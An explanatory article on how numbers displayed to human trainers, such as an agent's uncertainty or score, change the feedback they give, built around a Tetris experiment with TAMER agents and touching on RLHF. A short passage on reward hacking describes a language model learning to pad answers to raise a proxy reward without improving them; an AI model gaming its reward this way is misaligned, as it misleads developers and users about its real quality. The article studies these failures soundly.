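# How Metrics Shown to Human Trainers Distort the Feedback They Give

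## How people train machines with feedback, and what a visible metric can change

Learning from human feedback is a family of machine learning methods in which people judge what a computer system does, and the system adjusts to get better judgments. Engineers use it for tasks where they can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it. The people judging usually work at a screen, which may show them a number alongside the behaviour, such as how unsure the system is, how well it is scoring, or how often the person agrees with colleagues. Designers often add such numbers to help. But a person who watches a number may start trying to change it and neglect the purpose of the feedback.

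An agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, is a system that acts in an environment. A trainer gives feedback to a learning system as it acts, or chooses the examples it learns from. An annotator, usually paid by a company, labels or compares items for later training. The task objective is what the system is really supposed to do well.

### Approval given while the agent acts

Knox and Stone (2009) introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. A person watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval as it acts. In the version that Li, Whiteson and colleagues describe in *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, the trainer has one key for +1 and another for −1, and repeated presses strengthen the signal.

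The agent uses the presses to predict future presses. Write s for the situation the agent is in and a for an action it could take. The trainer is disposed to reward that action by some amount, H(s, a), which nobody can read off directly, so the agent keeps an estimate of it, Ĥ(s, a). At each time step the agent does the following:

1. It adds up the trainer's signals since the previous step. Call the total h.
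2. If h is not zero, it computes the error h − Ĥ(s, a) for the action it has just taken, and shifts the estimate to make that error smaller.
3. It looks at the new situation and takes the action with the highest estimate.

Suppose the agent predicted +0.4 for a move and the trainer pressed the disapproval key once. The error is −1.4, so the estimate for that move falls. If the trainer keeps disapproving, the estimate eventually drops below that of another move, and the agent tries that one instead.

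The estimate Ĥ is a reward model, a learned function that predicts how people would evaluate a behaviour. The system then tries to act in ways the function rates highly. TAMER's reward model covers only the immediate action, whereas in most reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, the agent adds up rewards far into the future. Knox and Stone argue that a human trainer makes this unnecessary, because the trainer already considers a move's later consequences when judging it.

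The agent does not update when the trainer is silent, since the trainer may have looked away or left. When the trainer does press a key, the agent's estimate generalises, so feedback about one situation also shifts its predictions for similar situations it has never met. If a trainer presses a key for a bad reason, the agent still learns from it and applies what it learned to those similar situations.

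### Choices between pairs of behaviours

Pressing keys at the right moment is tiring, and a complicated system may need far more practice than anyone can watch. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked people for comparisons instead. Contractors read a task description of one or two sentences, then watched pairs of video clips lasting one to two seconds each and picked the clip with the better behaviour. They could also answer that the clips were equally good or that they could not compare them.

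To get from choices to a reward model, the algorithm needs a preference model, which is an assumption about how a person's goals produce choices between two behaviours. Christiano and colleagues assumed that each moment of a clip has some hidden reward, and that a person tends to choose the clip with the larger total. If R(A) and R(B) are the totals for clips A and B, then

P(person chooses A) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))).

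If clips A and B have equal total rewards, the predicted probability that a person chooses A is 50 percent. If A's total is higher by 1, the probability is about 73 percent, and if it is higher by 3, about 95 percent. Chess ratings work on the same principle, with the gap between two players' Elo ratings predicting how often one beats the other. The algorithm works backwards from people's choices to find the rewards that would make those choices most probable. An answer of "equally good" counts as half a vote for each clip, and an answer of "cannot compare" is not recorded.

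Meanwhile, the agent trains on the predicted rewards, and its new behaviour supplies new clips. The software chooses which pairs the annotator sees by training several reward predictors in parallel and selecting the pairs on which they disagree most.

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use much the same procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes it as the dominant way of fitting these models to human preferences. Annotators rank several answers to a prompt, and if more than one annotator ranked the same answers, the developers combine the rankings. They use the rankings to fit a reward model that can score any answer, then train the language model to produce answers that score higher. Direct preference optimisation, a popular related method, trains the language model directly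 on the preferences, without a separate reward model. Errors in the annotators' choices matter there too, because the language model still learns from those choices.

### Proxy metrics and Goodhart's law

Suppose a teacher marks essays in a program that displays the share of pages with at least one comment. The task objective is that the students learn to write better, which nobody can measure at the time of marking. The share of commented pages is a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that stands in for the task objective but does not always track it. It is probably a decent proxy if the teacher never looks at it, since careful marking tends to produce comments. It becomes a much worse one if the teacher wants it to reach 100 percent, because writing "good" on every page would be enough.

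Goodhart's law, which comes from monetary policy, is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. In the early 1970s central banks began to target the quantity of money in the economy, and each picked the measure of money that had most steadily tracked national income, and hence inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) the surprise that the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart remarked that a pattern in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart meant this as a joke, based on limited observation rather than deeper analysis. The remark appears in Goodhart's *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). The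 best-known version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is Marilyn Strathern's restatement from 1997.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a related point about social statistics. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits Campbell with noticing the problem first and Goodhart with noticing it independently. Under Campbell's law, the more heavily people rely on a quantitative indicator for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the indicator, and the more likely it is to distort the activity it was meant to track. In the teacher's case, a figure of 100 percent no longer means careful marking, and the marking itself has got worse. For machine learning, the damage to the activity is more serious, because the agent learns from the trainers' judgments and not from the displayed metric.

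Managers have a shorter maxim, "you get what you measure". Bouwers, Visser and van Deursen discuss it in *Getting What You Measure*, which covers the metrics software companies use to run projects. Li and colleagues, who showed people training a Tetris program either its uncertainty or its score, applied the maxim to training agents, taking it to mean that people who see a metric concentrate on improving it and give other objectives less weight. The maxim is less pessimistic than Goodhart's law, because getting what you measure is desirable if the metric is close enough to the task objective.

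### Failures before and after the reward model

Much writing on AI safety applies Goodhart's law to machines, and it mostly concerns a different failure from the teacher's. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the procedure into three steps, each of which can go wrong in its own way: collecting feedback, fitting the reward model, and optimising the system against it.

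Reward hacking is a failure of the optimising step. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses r\* for what the developers want and r̃ for the proxy reward that the system trains on. Reward hacking occurs when training pushes the system towards outputs that raise r̃ while lowering r\*. For example, if annotators tended to prefer longer answers because they were usually more complete, a language model may learn to pad its answers without making them complete. This can happen even when annotators do their work honestly and well, because a single score cannot capture everything they care about, and a strong optimiser exploits what the score leaves out.

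Distorted feedback is a failure of collection that happens before there is any reward model to exploit. A person sees a number, tries to change it, and so records judgments they would not otherwise have recorded. The algorithm then fits those judgments accurately. An agent can follow the resulting reward model exactly, exploit nothing, and still learn the wrong thing. Goodhart's law applies here as it does in reward hacking, except that a person is optimising a metric on the screen, rather than a machine optimising its reward.

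Distorted feedback is harder to detect than reward hacking, which developers can sometimes catch by asking people to look again at outputs with suspiciously high scores. Developers usually check a reward model by testing whether it predicts human judgments they held back from its training. If those judgments came from the same people using the same screens, they carry the same distortion, and the model can score very well despite it. Training the agent less aggressively is a sensible precaution against reward hacking, but it does not correct the judgments.

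The two failures can also occur together, since distorted feedback leaves errors in the reward model for an agent to exploit later.

### Amount, allocation and content

A displayed metric is a proxy metric that trainers can see while giving feedback. The learning algorithm need not receive it as input. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the algorithm had no access to the numbers on the screen, so the numbers could affect the agent only through what the trainer did.

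The trainer's actions become data. Casper and colleagues write the data behind a reward model as a list of n pairs (x, y), where x is an example of behaviour and y is the feedback on it. A displayed metric can therefore change the number of pairs, the examples or the feedback.

It can change the amount of feedback, which is n. The teacher who watches the corner of the screen may simply write more comments.

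A visible metric can change the allocation, which is the choice of situations x that receive feedback. A teacher who sees a count of the pages with comments may look for pages without any and spend less time on the page where the argument fails, because that page already has a comment. The count measures coverage, meaning how much of the range of possible situations has received any feedback, right or wrong.

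And it can change the content, y. The teacher who has nothing to say about page four writes something anyway.

None of these changes has to be harmful. A teacher who looks for unmarked pages may find a mistake on one of them, and many trainers already give too little feedback. A change in content is the most worrying of the three, because a judgment made up to move a number is wrong in itself, while extra or relocated feedback may still be honest. Casper and colleagues note that researchers often model feedback as depending on the person, the example and random noise. Such a model does not treat the number on the screen as a separate factor. If that number pushes everyone's answers in the same direction, the errors will not cancel out as random ones do.

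How much a visible metric can change feedback depends on the form of the feedback. A TAMER trainer decides when to press a key, which key to press, and which moves to judge, so a metric can influence all three. For an annotator who compares clips, software chooses the pairs and someone else often sets how many there are. A metric can then influence mainly the annotator's judgments of the clips, though an annotator who often answers "cannot compare" also affects which pairs enter the data.

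### Metrics that are only shown and metrics that carry pay

So far nothing happens to the teacher if the number stays low. Now suppose the school pays a bonus for reaching 100 percent, or dismisses teachers who fall below 80. The screen looks the same, but the teacher has a reason to raise the number even when they know it is a poor guide to good marking.

InformIT's *The Intended Uses of Performance Measurement in Organizations* similarly distinguishes motivational measurements, which are meant to spur the people being measured, from informational ones, which managers value for what they can learn from them. The person at the screen may not see a measurement the way the manager intends it. According to a summary in Psych Safety's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements*, the management scholar V. F. Ridgway argued in 1956 that people are likely to read even a purely informational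 measure as a definition of what matters in the job. If that is right, a number can influence people even when no money depends on it. A trainer who sees an uncertainty bar may reasonably conclude that they are supposed to lower it.

Casper and colleagues point out that companies often pay annotators per example, which rewards cutting corners. Coyne lists two common checks on annotators, agreement with labels that the designers supplied and agreement with one another, and asks whether annotators who give too many unexpected answers should be removed from the pool. Annotators may never see such a score, in which case it is not a displayed metric, but those who know it exists can still guess how they are scored and work towards that guess.

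Evidence about metrics tied to pay does not establish how people respond when a metric is only displayed. If annotators distort their answers to keep their jobs, the pressure to stay employed may explain the entire effect. Inferring from displayed metrics to paid ones is safer, because people who try to raise a number that earns them nothing will presumably still do so when their wages depend on it.

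## Trainers shown an agent's uncertainty or its score in Tetris

Li and colleagues wanted to give people who train TAMER agents some of the help that a confused student's questions give a teacher. Trainers ordinarily see only the agent playing. The experiment added a bar graph above the game, which showed some trainers the agent's uncertainty and others its score. Li and colleagues predicted that trainers who saw either graph would train for longer and give more feedback, and that their agents would play better as a result.

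People who saw the uncertainty graph gave by far the most feedback, yet their agents finished with the lowest average score. Li, Hung and colleagues presented the experiment in a 2013 conference paper, *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, and a longer journal article appeared online in 2015. There is fairly good evidence that the graphs changed how much feedback people gave, but only weak evidence that they changed how well the agents played.

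### Training a Tetris player with two keys

In Tetris, pieces made of four blocks fall one at a time onto a board, which in this experiment was 10 columns wide and 20 rows high. A row disappears when it is full, and the game ends when the stack passes the top. Each of the 200 cells can be full or empty, so there are around 2²⁰⁰ possible boards, and a trainer can judge only a tiny fraction of them.

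The agent therefore describes each board with 46 numbers, called features. Ten are the column heights, and nine are the height differences between neighbouring columns. Four more are the maximum height, the number of holes, and the total and maximum depth of the wells (narrow gaps between taller columns). The other 23 are the squares of these. For every place where the falling piece could land, the agent calculates how the features would change. It uses those changes to compute Ĥ(s, a), its estimate of how the trainer would judge that placement. The agent rotates and slides the piece into position itself, so the trainer judges only where pieces land.

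Trainers pressed "/" to approve and "z" to disapprove, and the screen flashed blue or red to confirm it.

Knox and Stone used a linear model for their Tetris agent, which makes the effect of a key press easy to follow. Ĥ is a weighted sum of the feature changes, and after each key press every weight moves by

step size × error × change in that feature.

Suppose all the weights are zero, and the agent makes a placement that leaves two new holes. The agent predicts 0 and the trainer presses the disapproval key, so the error is −1. With a step size of 0.1, the weight on holes changes by 0.1 × (−1) × 2 = −0.2. The agent then predicts less approval for any placement that adds a hole, anywhere on the board. If the trainer had pressed the approval key by mistake, the weight would have risen to +0.2, and the agent would have begun to favour placements that add holes. A careless key press can therefore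 do more damage than not pressing a key, which leaves the weights unchanged.

### The uncertainty graph

The first graph had one bar for each piece. To calculate its height, the software looked through all the boards that had already received feedback and found the three most similar to the current one. It then took a weighted average of their distances:

U = 0.55 × d₁ + 0.30 × d₂ + 0.15 × d₃

Here d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the straight-line distances to the most similar board, the second most similar and the third. To calculate each distance, the software squares the difference between the two boards in every feature, adds up the squares and takes the square root.

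If the three distances are 10, 12 and 20, then U = 5.5 + 3.6 + 3.0 = 12.1. When the trainer presses a key, the current board joins the boards that have received feedback. Its distance from itself is 0, so the three smallest distances become 0, 10 and 12. U falls to 0 + 3.0 + 1.8 = 4.8, which shortens the bar by 60 percent.

The formula includes the boards that received feedback but not the feedback itself, so wrong feedback shortens the bar as much as right feedback. Contradictory feedback does not lengthen the bar, so a trainer could approve of a placement on one board, disapprove of the same placement on a nearly identical board, and still see a very short bar.

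The formula measures coverage, which is quite different from what people usually mean by uncertainty. The bar can be close to zero even when the agent predicts almost the same approval for two placements and so has little basis for choosing between them. Li and colleagues knew the measure was coarse, but chose it because they expected it to draw as much feedback as possible. They reasoned that a trainer could best reduce the agent's uncertainty and improve its play at the same time by judging as many different boards as possible. That is reasonable if the trainer has a real opinion about each board, but a trainer who doesn't can still shorten the bar by guessing.

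The trainer also saw immediately how feedback changed the uncertainty. A pink bar showed the uncertainty before each piece landed. If the trainer gave feedback, the software recalculated the uncertainty and showed it as a dark blue bar, with a new pink bar beside it for the next piece. Each new piece changes the board, so the distance to the nearest judged board is usually above zero again. A trainer who wanted to keep the bars short would have had to press a key for almost every piece.

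The real values were much larger than those in the example, with averages somewhere between 120 and 170, probably because of the squared features. If the tallest columns on two boards are 8 and 10 blocks high, the heights differ by 2 but their squares differ by 36. Trainers never saw these values, because the axis was labeled only "high" and "low".

### The score graph

In the second graph, each bar's height was the number of lines the agent had cleared in one game. The bar for the current game was pink and grew as the agent cleared lines, while bars for earlier games were dark blue. The axis went up to 10 lines at first and was extended as scores improved.

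This bar rises only when the agent clears lines, so a trainer has to teach it something useful rather than just press a key. Li and colleagues also judged the finished agents by lines cleared, so for this group the displayed metric and the task objective were almost the same.

The two graphs were designed to look alike so that appearance could not explain a difference in results, but they responded at different speeds. The uncertainty bar moved as soon as the trainer pressed a key, whereas the score bar moved only when the agent completed a line, perhaps many pieces later. If trainers gave more feedback with the uncertainty graph, it may be partly because people enjoy pressing a key and watching something happen. The experiment cannot separate that enjoyment from a wish to reduce the agent's uncertainty. A third graph, with a bar that responded at once but measured something closer to good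 play, would have helped.

### The trainers

Li and colleagues recruited 70 people, aged 19 to 63, from more than ten countries through email, a Facebook page, flyers and posters. Some had a background in AI, and at least eight could not program. Everyone trained an agent over the internet, and the instructions asked them to teach it Tetris by giving positive and negative feedback. Those who would see a graph also got an explanation of it. They could all train as often as they liked for seven days, so the amount of training was one of the study's outcomes.

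The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups in equal numbers. They then removed 19 people who either never started or trained more than one agent because they came back under the wrong ID. Of the 51 who remained, 16 had the ordinary interface (the control group), 19 had the uncertainty graph and 16 had the score graph. Each group must have started with about 23 people, so the uncertainty group lost around four and the other two lost around seven each.

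Removing people after random assignment can bias a comparison. In this case, people were removed for returning under the wrong ID, so some of them were probably among the keener trainers. The groups were so small that losing two or three keen trainers from one could noticeably change its average. It is unclear how many people in each group made this mistake.

### How much people trained

The table compares each graph with the control group, in the wording of the journal article. The p-values for key presses come from the conference paper, which reports them more precisely.

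| | Ordinary interface | Score graph | Uncertainty graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainers analysed | 16 | 16 | 19 |
| Time spent training | baseline | 2.2 times more (p < 0.02) | 1.3 times longer (p = 0.05) |
| Pieces placed during training | baseline | 5.7 times more (p < 0.01) | 2.7 times more (p = 0.076) |
| Key presses | baseline | 1.7 times more (p = 0.034) | 3.9 times more (p = 0.016) |
| Lines cleared per game by the final agent | 926.5 | 1241.8 (p = 0.27) | 645.1 (p = 0.24) |

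A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the graph had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05. All the tests here are one-tailed, so they count only differences in one direction. This is defensible for the amount of feedback, since the researchers had predicted an increase. A two-tailed test, which counts both directions, would roughly double the p-values for key presses, to 0.07 for the score graph and 0.03 for the uncertainty graph. The evidence for an increase is therefore stronger for the uncertainty graph.

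The phrase "3.9 times more" is ambiguous. In the conference paper, Li and colleagues describe the same increase as "390% more", which strictly means 4.9 times the control group's total. They may have meant 3.9 times the total, which would still be a large increase.

People with the score graph watched the agent place far more pieces than the control group did, but their key presses rose much less, so they pressed keys less than half as often per piece. People with the uncertainty graph pressed keys around 1.3 to 1.4 times as often per piece as the control group. Both graphs kept people training, so engagement alone does not explain why the uncertainty group gave so much more feedback per piece than the score group. A bar that needs a new key press for each piece would produce this pattern.

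These rates are rough because they come from group averages, which one very persistent trainer can shift substantially. A trainer could also press a key several times for the same placement, but repeated presses do not account for the whole increase, since both groups with graphs also gave feedback on significantly more pieces than the control group.

Trainers could change how fast the pieces fell, and the score group seems to have sped up the game. They saw 5.7 times more pieces than the control group in only 2.2 times more time, so they were probably playing at least twice as fast. That would make sense if they were waiting to see the next score.

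All the control trainers had stopped giving feedback by the time their agents had placed 2,800 pieces. After 6,000 pieces, only trainers who saw the uncertainty graph were still giving it. The longest training run reached about 20,000 pieces.

### How well the agents played

Li and colleagues saved a copy of each agent after every 200 pieces and had each copy play 20 games without its trainer. The final agents in the control group cleared an average of 926.5 lines per game. The final agents whose trainers saw the score averaged 1241.8 lines (34 percent more), and those whose trainers saw the uncertainty averaged 645.1 (30 percent fewer).

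Neither difference was significant. If the graphs had no effect, a difference at least this large in the same direction would turn up about a quarter of the time for each graph. The researchers had predicted that the uncertainty graph would improve the agents' play, but the p-value of 0.24 they report for it comes from a one-tailed test in the opposite direction. A one-tailed test of their prediction would give about 0.76. Two-tailed tests would give about 0.53 for the score graph and 0.48 for the uncertainty graph.

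The p-values also allow a rough estimate of how uncertain the differences are. The t statistics in both papers can't be used for this because they match the thresholds for significance rather than the observed results. The 95 percent range runs from about 700 lines worse than the control group to 1,300 lines better for the score graph, and from about 1,100 lines worse to 500 lines better for the uncertainty graph. The data are therefore compatible with the uncertainty graph doing serious harm, having no effect, or helping quite a lot.

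The ranges are so wide because some trainers produced much better agents than others. The same p-values imply a standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread between agents, of more than 1,000 lines, which is larger than the control group's average. Tetris scores vary this much because an agent that plays slightly better can survive far longer. In Knox and Stone's 2009 experiment, one game of 809 lines visibly raised the average for all nine trainers. Playing 20 test games per agent averages out luck within the games but does not reduce the differences between trainers.

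Li and colleagues suggest that the differences may have missed significance because the sample was too small. If the true effects are as large as the observed ones, a study would need around 300 trainers in each group, rather than 16 and 19, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting them with a two-tailed test. The groups were not unusually small for this kind of research. *Deep TAMER* (2017), which extended the method to more complicated inputs such as those of a bowling game, compared two groups of nine trainers, although it tested no displayed metric.

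The journal article's abstract claims much more than these results support. Li and colleagues write there that the agent's performance "increases only in response to the addition of performance-oriented information". In the results section, they acknowledge that the differences are not significant, but a few lines later they write that the displays "have great effect on agent's performance". The conference paper's conclusion more carefully calls the improvement substantial "though not significant". A reader who saw only the abstract would think the experiment had established both effects.

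Their main argument for taking the differences seriously is that they were consistent. Throughout training, the score group's average stayed above the control group's, and the uncertainty group's stayed below it. This consistency adds less evidence than it seems to, because the fourteen points on each curve are closer to one observation than to fourteen. Each point comes from the same agents a little later in training, so a group that happened to contain two or three very good trainers would stay ahead throughout. And once a trainer stopped, that agent's final score counted towards every later average.

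Li and colleagues also did not test the two graphs against each other. They compared each only with the control group, although the largest gap, nearly 600 lines, was between the score group and the uncertainty group. A designer deciding which graph to show would care about that comparison.

All this extra feedback still produced no visible improvement, which may be partly due to its timing. Li and colleagues observe that the agents made all their progress during roughly the first 600 pieces, and that much of the uncertainty group's extra feedback came later, when there was little left to gain. Such late feedback could be wasted without being harmful. To explain why the agents might have become worse, the researchers examined which boards received feedback and ran simulations of trainers who sometimes pressed keys at random.

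They also argue that showing trainers the uncertainty reduced it. The average did fall, but the uncertainty formula makes this hard to interpret. Any feedback on a new board tends to bring later boards closer to one with feedback, whatever the trainer intended. A conscientious trainer who gave more feedback would also have lowered the average.

### Empathetic trainers

Of the 51 trainers, 38 filled in a questionnaire afterwards. It included 13 items from the Empathy Quotient, a standard self-report scale, and 14 items on competitiveness. Li and colleagues expected empathetic trainers to spend more time training and end up with a better agent if they saw the uncertainty graph, and expected the same of competitive trainers who saw the score graph.

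In the uncertainty group, the more empathetic trainers produced worse agents (r = −0.73, p = 0.004). Distraction may explain this. Perhaps people who respond quickly to someone else's confusion felt they had to do something about a long uncertainty bar, and pressed keys when they had no judgment to give.

The result is too uncertain to support that explanation. The p-value implies that the correlation comes from only about 13 people, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.3 to −0.9. It is also one of 24 correlations, because the researchers tested two personality traits against three outcomes, for each of the three groups and for everyone together. Three of the 24 had p-values below 0.05, and about one would be expected to by chance if none of the relationships were real. The usual strict correction for 24 tests requires a p-value below about 0.002, and this one was 0.004.

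The other correlations do not fit the distraction explanation very well either. If empathetic people pressed more keys to comfort an uncertain agent, empathy should correlate with more feedback in the uncertainty group, but that correlation was weak (r = 0.23, p = 0.45). The correlation was stronger in the score group (r = 0.60, p = 0.024), where empathy had no visible relationship with how well the agent played. Distraction could still have changed which boards people judged or which key they pressed, but these correlations do not test that.

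None of the twelve correlations with competitiveness was significant, and all were slightly negative, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Li and colleagues take the lack of significant correlations as further evidence that the score graph itself, rather than the personality of the people who saw it, affected the quality of feedback. This evidence is weak because only around 14 questionnaires came from that group.

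### Attempts to repeat the result

No other research group appears to have published a replication. The closest independent work is an older experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal. According to Li and colleagues, its agent revealed its uncertainty through its gaze, and people gave it less redundant guidance, but it did not learn any better. The experiment used a different kind of feedback and a different signal, so it is weak evidence about the effect of a bar graph. It does suggest that people can respond to an agent's uncertainty by giving more selective help instead of just more help.

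The original team repeated part of the design a year later. Li, Hung and colleagues (2014), in *Leveraging Social Networks to Motivate Humans to Train Agents*, recruited 85 trainers on Facebook and divided them among four interfaces: the ordinary one, one with the score graph, and two that added a leaderboard. They dropped the uncertainty graph, so the study cannot show whether the surprising result for that graph would recur. The design allowed a second test of the score graph, but the short paper concentrates on the leaderboards and does not compare the score graph directly with the ordinary interface. The longer account by Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2017), *Social interaction for efficient agent learning from human reward*, also concentrates on the leaderboards.

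A much larger study followed at the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, where 561 visitors trained agents to play Infinite Mario, a platform game. *A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward* (Li, Hung and Whiteson, 2015) had enough participants for a far better test of whether a score display helps, but every group saw the display, including the control group. The paper cites the Tetris experiment and a later one on competition as having shown that agents perform better when trainers can see how the agents are doing and how they rank against others. The published comparison for the score graph on its own is still the one from 2013, which had 16 trainers in each group and a p-value of 0.27.

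## Why the trainers who watched uncertainty may have taught worse

Li and colleagues were surprised that the agents in the uncertainty group had a lower average, and suggest that the graph distracted the trainers. In their account, some trainers pressed keys just to shorten the bar, even for placements they had no opinion about, and the agent learned from those presses as if they were judgments. The researchers looked for signs of this in the boards that trainers chose to judge, then simulated trainers who sometimes pressed keys at random. The results fit the distraction account but also fit several others, including one that involves no careless feedback.

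### Which boards the trainers judged

Boards with 46 features can't be plotted directly, so Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of features along which data vary most, to all the boards that agents in the three groups had visited. The first combination accounts for 45.01 percent of the variance and mainly reflects the stack's height and number of holes. The second accounts for 9.49 percent and reflects the stack's outline, separating n-shaped stacks, which are tall in the middle, from u-shaped ones, which are tall at the edges.

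For the first 300 pieces, trainers in all three groups gave feedback on similar boards. From about piece 301, the boards the uncertainty group judged began to differ, especially from the control group's. After piece 600, trainers who saw the score mostly judged boards that were neither strongly n-shaped nor strongly u-shaped (an outline score near zero). The uncertainty group judged a much wider range, including many n-shaped boards. Some trainers in that group judged a narrower range, and their agents played better.

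The distraction account predicts this pattern, because unusual boards produced long bars and a trainer who wanted short bars had most reason to press a key for those boards. But a conscientious trainer would have done the same. The researchers had hoped the graph would direct feedback to unfamiliar boards, and it apparently did. The analysis covers which boards received feedback but not whether the feedback was right.

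Cause and effect could also run the other way. Trainers can judge only the boards their agent creates, and a poor agent builds lopsided stacks that a good one avoids. Trainers with good agents would then give narrower feedback because they saw fewer odd boards. Li and colleagues reply that the difference appeared early, when the agents had learned too little to be creating different boards. This is only partly convincing, because the agents made all their progress in roughly the first 600 pieces and were about halfway through it by piece 300. A better test would compare how often trainers in each group pressed a key when they saw an n-shaped board. The plots don't allow this comparison, because the points for boards with feedback cover the points for boards without it.

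The uncertainty group also contributed more points to the plots, and a larger sample tends to include more extreme values. This probably explains only a little of the difference, because if outline scores follow a bell curve, going from 1,000 points to 4,000 widens the expected range by only about a tenth. A more serious problem is that each point represents a board, not a trainer. As trainers dropped out, the later plots depended increasingly on those who continued, and a few of them could have produced much of the spread.

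### Simulating trainers who press keys at random

Li and colleagues then modelled a distracted trainer. This trainer gives the appropriate feedback for any placement that seems good or bad. If a placement seems neutral, the trainer presses a random key with probability ε and otherwise does nothing. The simulation worked as follows:

1. Take the training record of one person in the control group, who saw no graph.
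2. Go through the placements that received no feedback. With probability ε, add approval or disapproval at random.
3. Train a new TAMER agent on the altered record.
4. Calculate the average uncertainty during training and the number of lines the finished agent clears.
5. Do this ten times for each of the 16 control trainers and for each value of ε (0.1, 0.2, 0.25, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5).

This makes 960 simulated training runs. The random presses replace only silence, so the share of feedback that is random depends on how often the trainer judges placements as well as on ε. With an ε of 0.25, a fifth of the feedback is random if the trainer judges half of all placements, and half of it is random if the trainer judges only a fifth of them.

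As ε rose, the average uncertainty and the number of lines cleared both generally fell. At ε = 0.25, both were very close to those of the real uncertainty group. Li and colleagues conclude that the group's behaviour best fits a model in which trainers replaced a quarter of their silences with random feedback.

The match on uncertainty is weak evidence that the group's feedback was random, because perfectly accurate feedback on the same boards would have lowered the uncertainty by exactly as much. The match gives some indication of how much feedback the group added, but not of its quality.

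Only the number of lines cleared measures quality. The uncertainty group's average did not differ significantly from the control group's, so ε could also be zero.

An ε of 0.25 fits the uncertainty best only for the first 400 pieces. After that, the real group's uncertainty was clearly lower than the simulation's, and an ε of 0.5 fits better, but that value gives too little uncertainty early on and predicts the agents' final play poorly. Li and colleagues infer that trainers became more distracted once their agents stopped improving. They argue that 0.25 can still predict the final scores correctly because the additional random feedback came after the learning that mattered.

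This requires late random feedback to be nearly harmless, which is questionable. A TAMER agent keeps updating after its play levels off, so a random press at piece 2,000 still changes its weights. A simulated trainer whose ε rises from 0.25 to 0.5 after 400 pieces would test this, but the article reports no such run. It is also possible that the later feedback was mostly honest.

Another reason for caution is that the simulation replays old records, so it may exaggerate the harm that random feedback does during live training. If random feedback leads a live agent to make bad placements, the trainer sees them and can press the disapproval key. The simulation's recorded feedback came from people in the control group who were reacting to a different agent, so it cannot correct the new agent's mistakes.

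### How random feedback can do harm

Random feedback on neutral placements can do harm even though approval and disapproval cancel out on average. Li and colleagues do not explain why, but the mechanism can be derived from how the agent learns.

Suppose the trainer is truly neutral about a placement, so that the correct estimate is H(s, a) = 0. A random press gives +1 or −1 with equal probability. The average is 0, which is correct, but each press is wrong by 1. The average of n random presses typically misses zero by

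1/√n.

The value is 1 for a single press, 0.5 for four and 0.1 for a hundred. A Tetris trainer hardly ever sees the same board twice, so n is usually 1 for any board.

The agent uses the same weights for every board, so the errors from random presses on different boards partly cancel out. If it fitted its 46 weights to N random presses by least squares, the average squared error in its predictions for those boards would be 46/N. With 460 presses, that is 0.1, a typical error of about 0.3. But the random presses also make its predictions less accurate for boards on which the trainer has a real opinion.

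TAMER adjusts its weights a little after each press instead of computing a least-squares fit. With a constant step size, the latest presses always affect the weights, so the error from random presses never averages away. For a single weight with a step size of 0.1 and a feature change of 1, the typical error is about 0.23, however many random presses there are.

These errors affect play because the agent always takes the placement with the highest estimate. Suppose one placement's correct value is 0.5 and the agent estimates it correctly. Ten others have a correct value of 0, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.3. The agent then has a 39 percent chance of choosing a worse placement, because only one of the ten estimates has to exceed 0.5. In practice the placements share weights, so their errors are not independent,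 and the chance would probably be lower.

Random feedback also has a benefit, so its overall effect is hard to predict from theory alone. An agent that wrongly predicts approval for a neutral placement gets no correction if the trainer stays silent. On average, random presses move that prediction towards the correct value, zero. In the simulation, the harm outweighed this benefit.

Work on other learners also suggests that noisy feedback slows or damages learning. In the simulations in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025), the agent took longer to reach a good policy as a larger share of its feedback came from a uniformly random source. In *CANDERE-COACH* (2024), ordinary Deep TAMER agents performed poorly when 30 percent of their feedback was noisy, while a version that filtered out suspicious feedback still learned. Both are harsher tests than the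 Tetris simulation because noise replaced real judgments, whereas the simulated Tetris trainers kept all their real judgments and added noise to them.

### Other explanations

Divided attention may also have made the teaching worse, even if no one pressed keys at random. The uncertainty bar changed with every piece, so trainers who watched it had less time to study the board. They might have misjudged a placement, or pressed a key so late that the agent applied the feedback to the next piece. The score bar moved much less often, so it would have distracted trainers less.

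People make such mistakes even in a simple task. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, asked people to teach a virtual dog to run towards approaching rats. They estimated that volunteers misjudged the dog's action 8.5 percent of the time, and paid online workers in another study 3.4 percent of the time. Participants mentioned mixing up the buttons and mistiming their feedback. Mistakes on clear-cut placements do more damage than random presses on neutral ones. If a good placement deserves +1 and the trainer presses the disapproval key, the feedback is wrong by 2, and other mistakes on good placements can't cancel this out because they err in the same direction.

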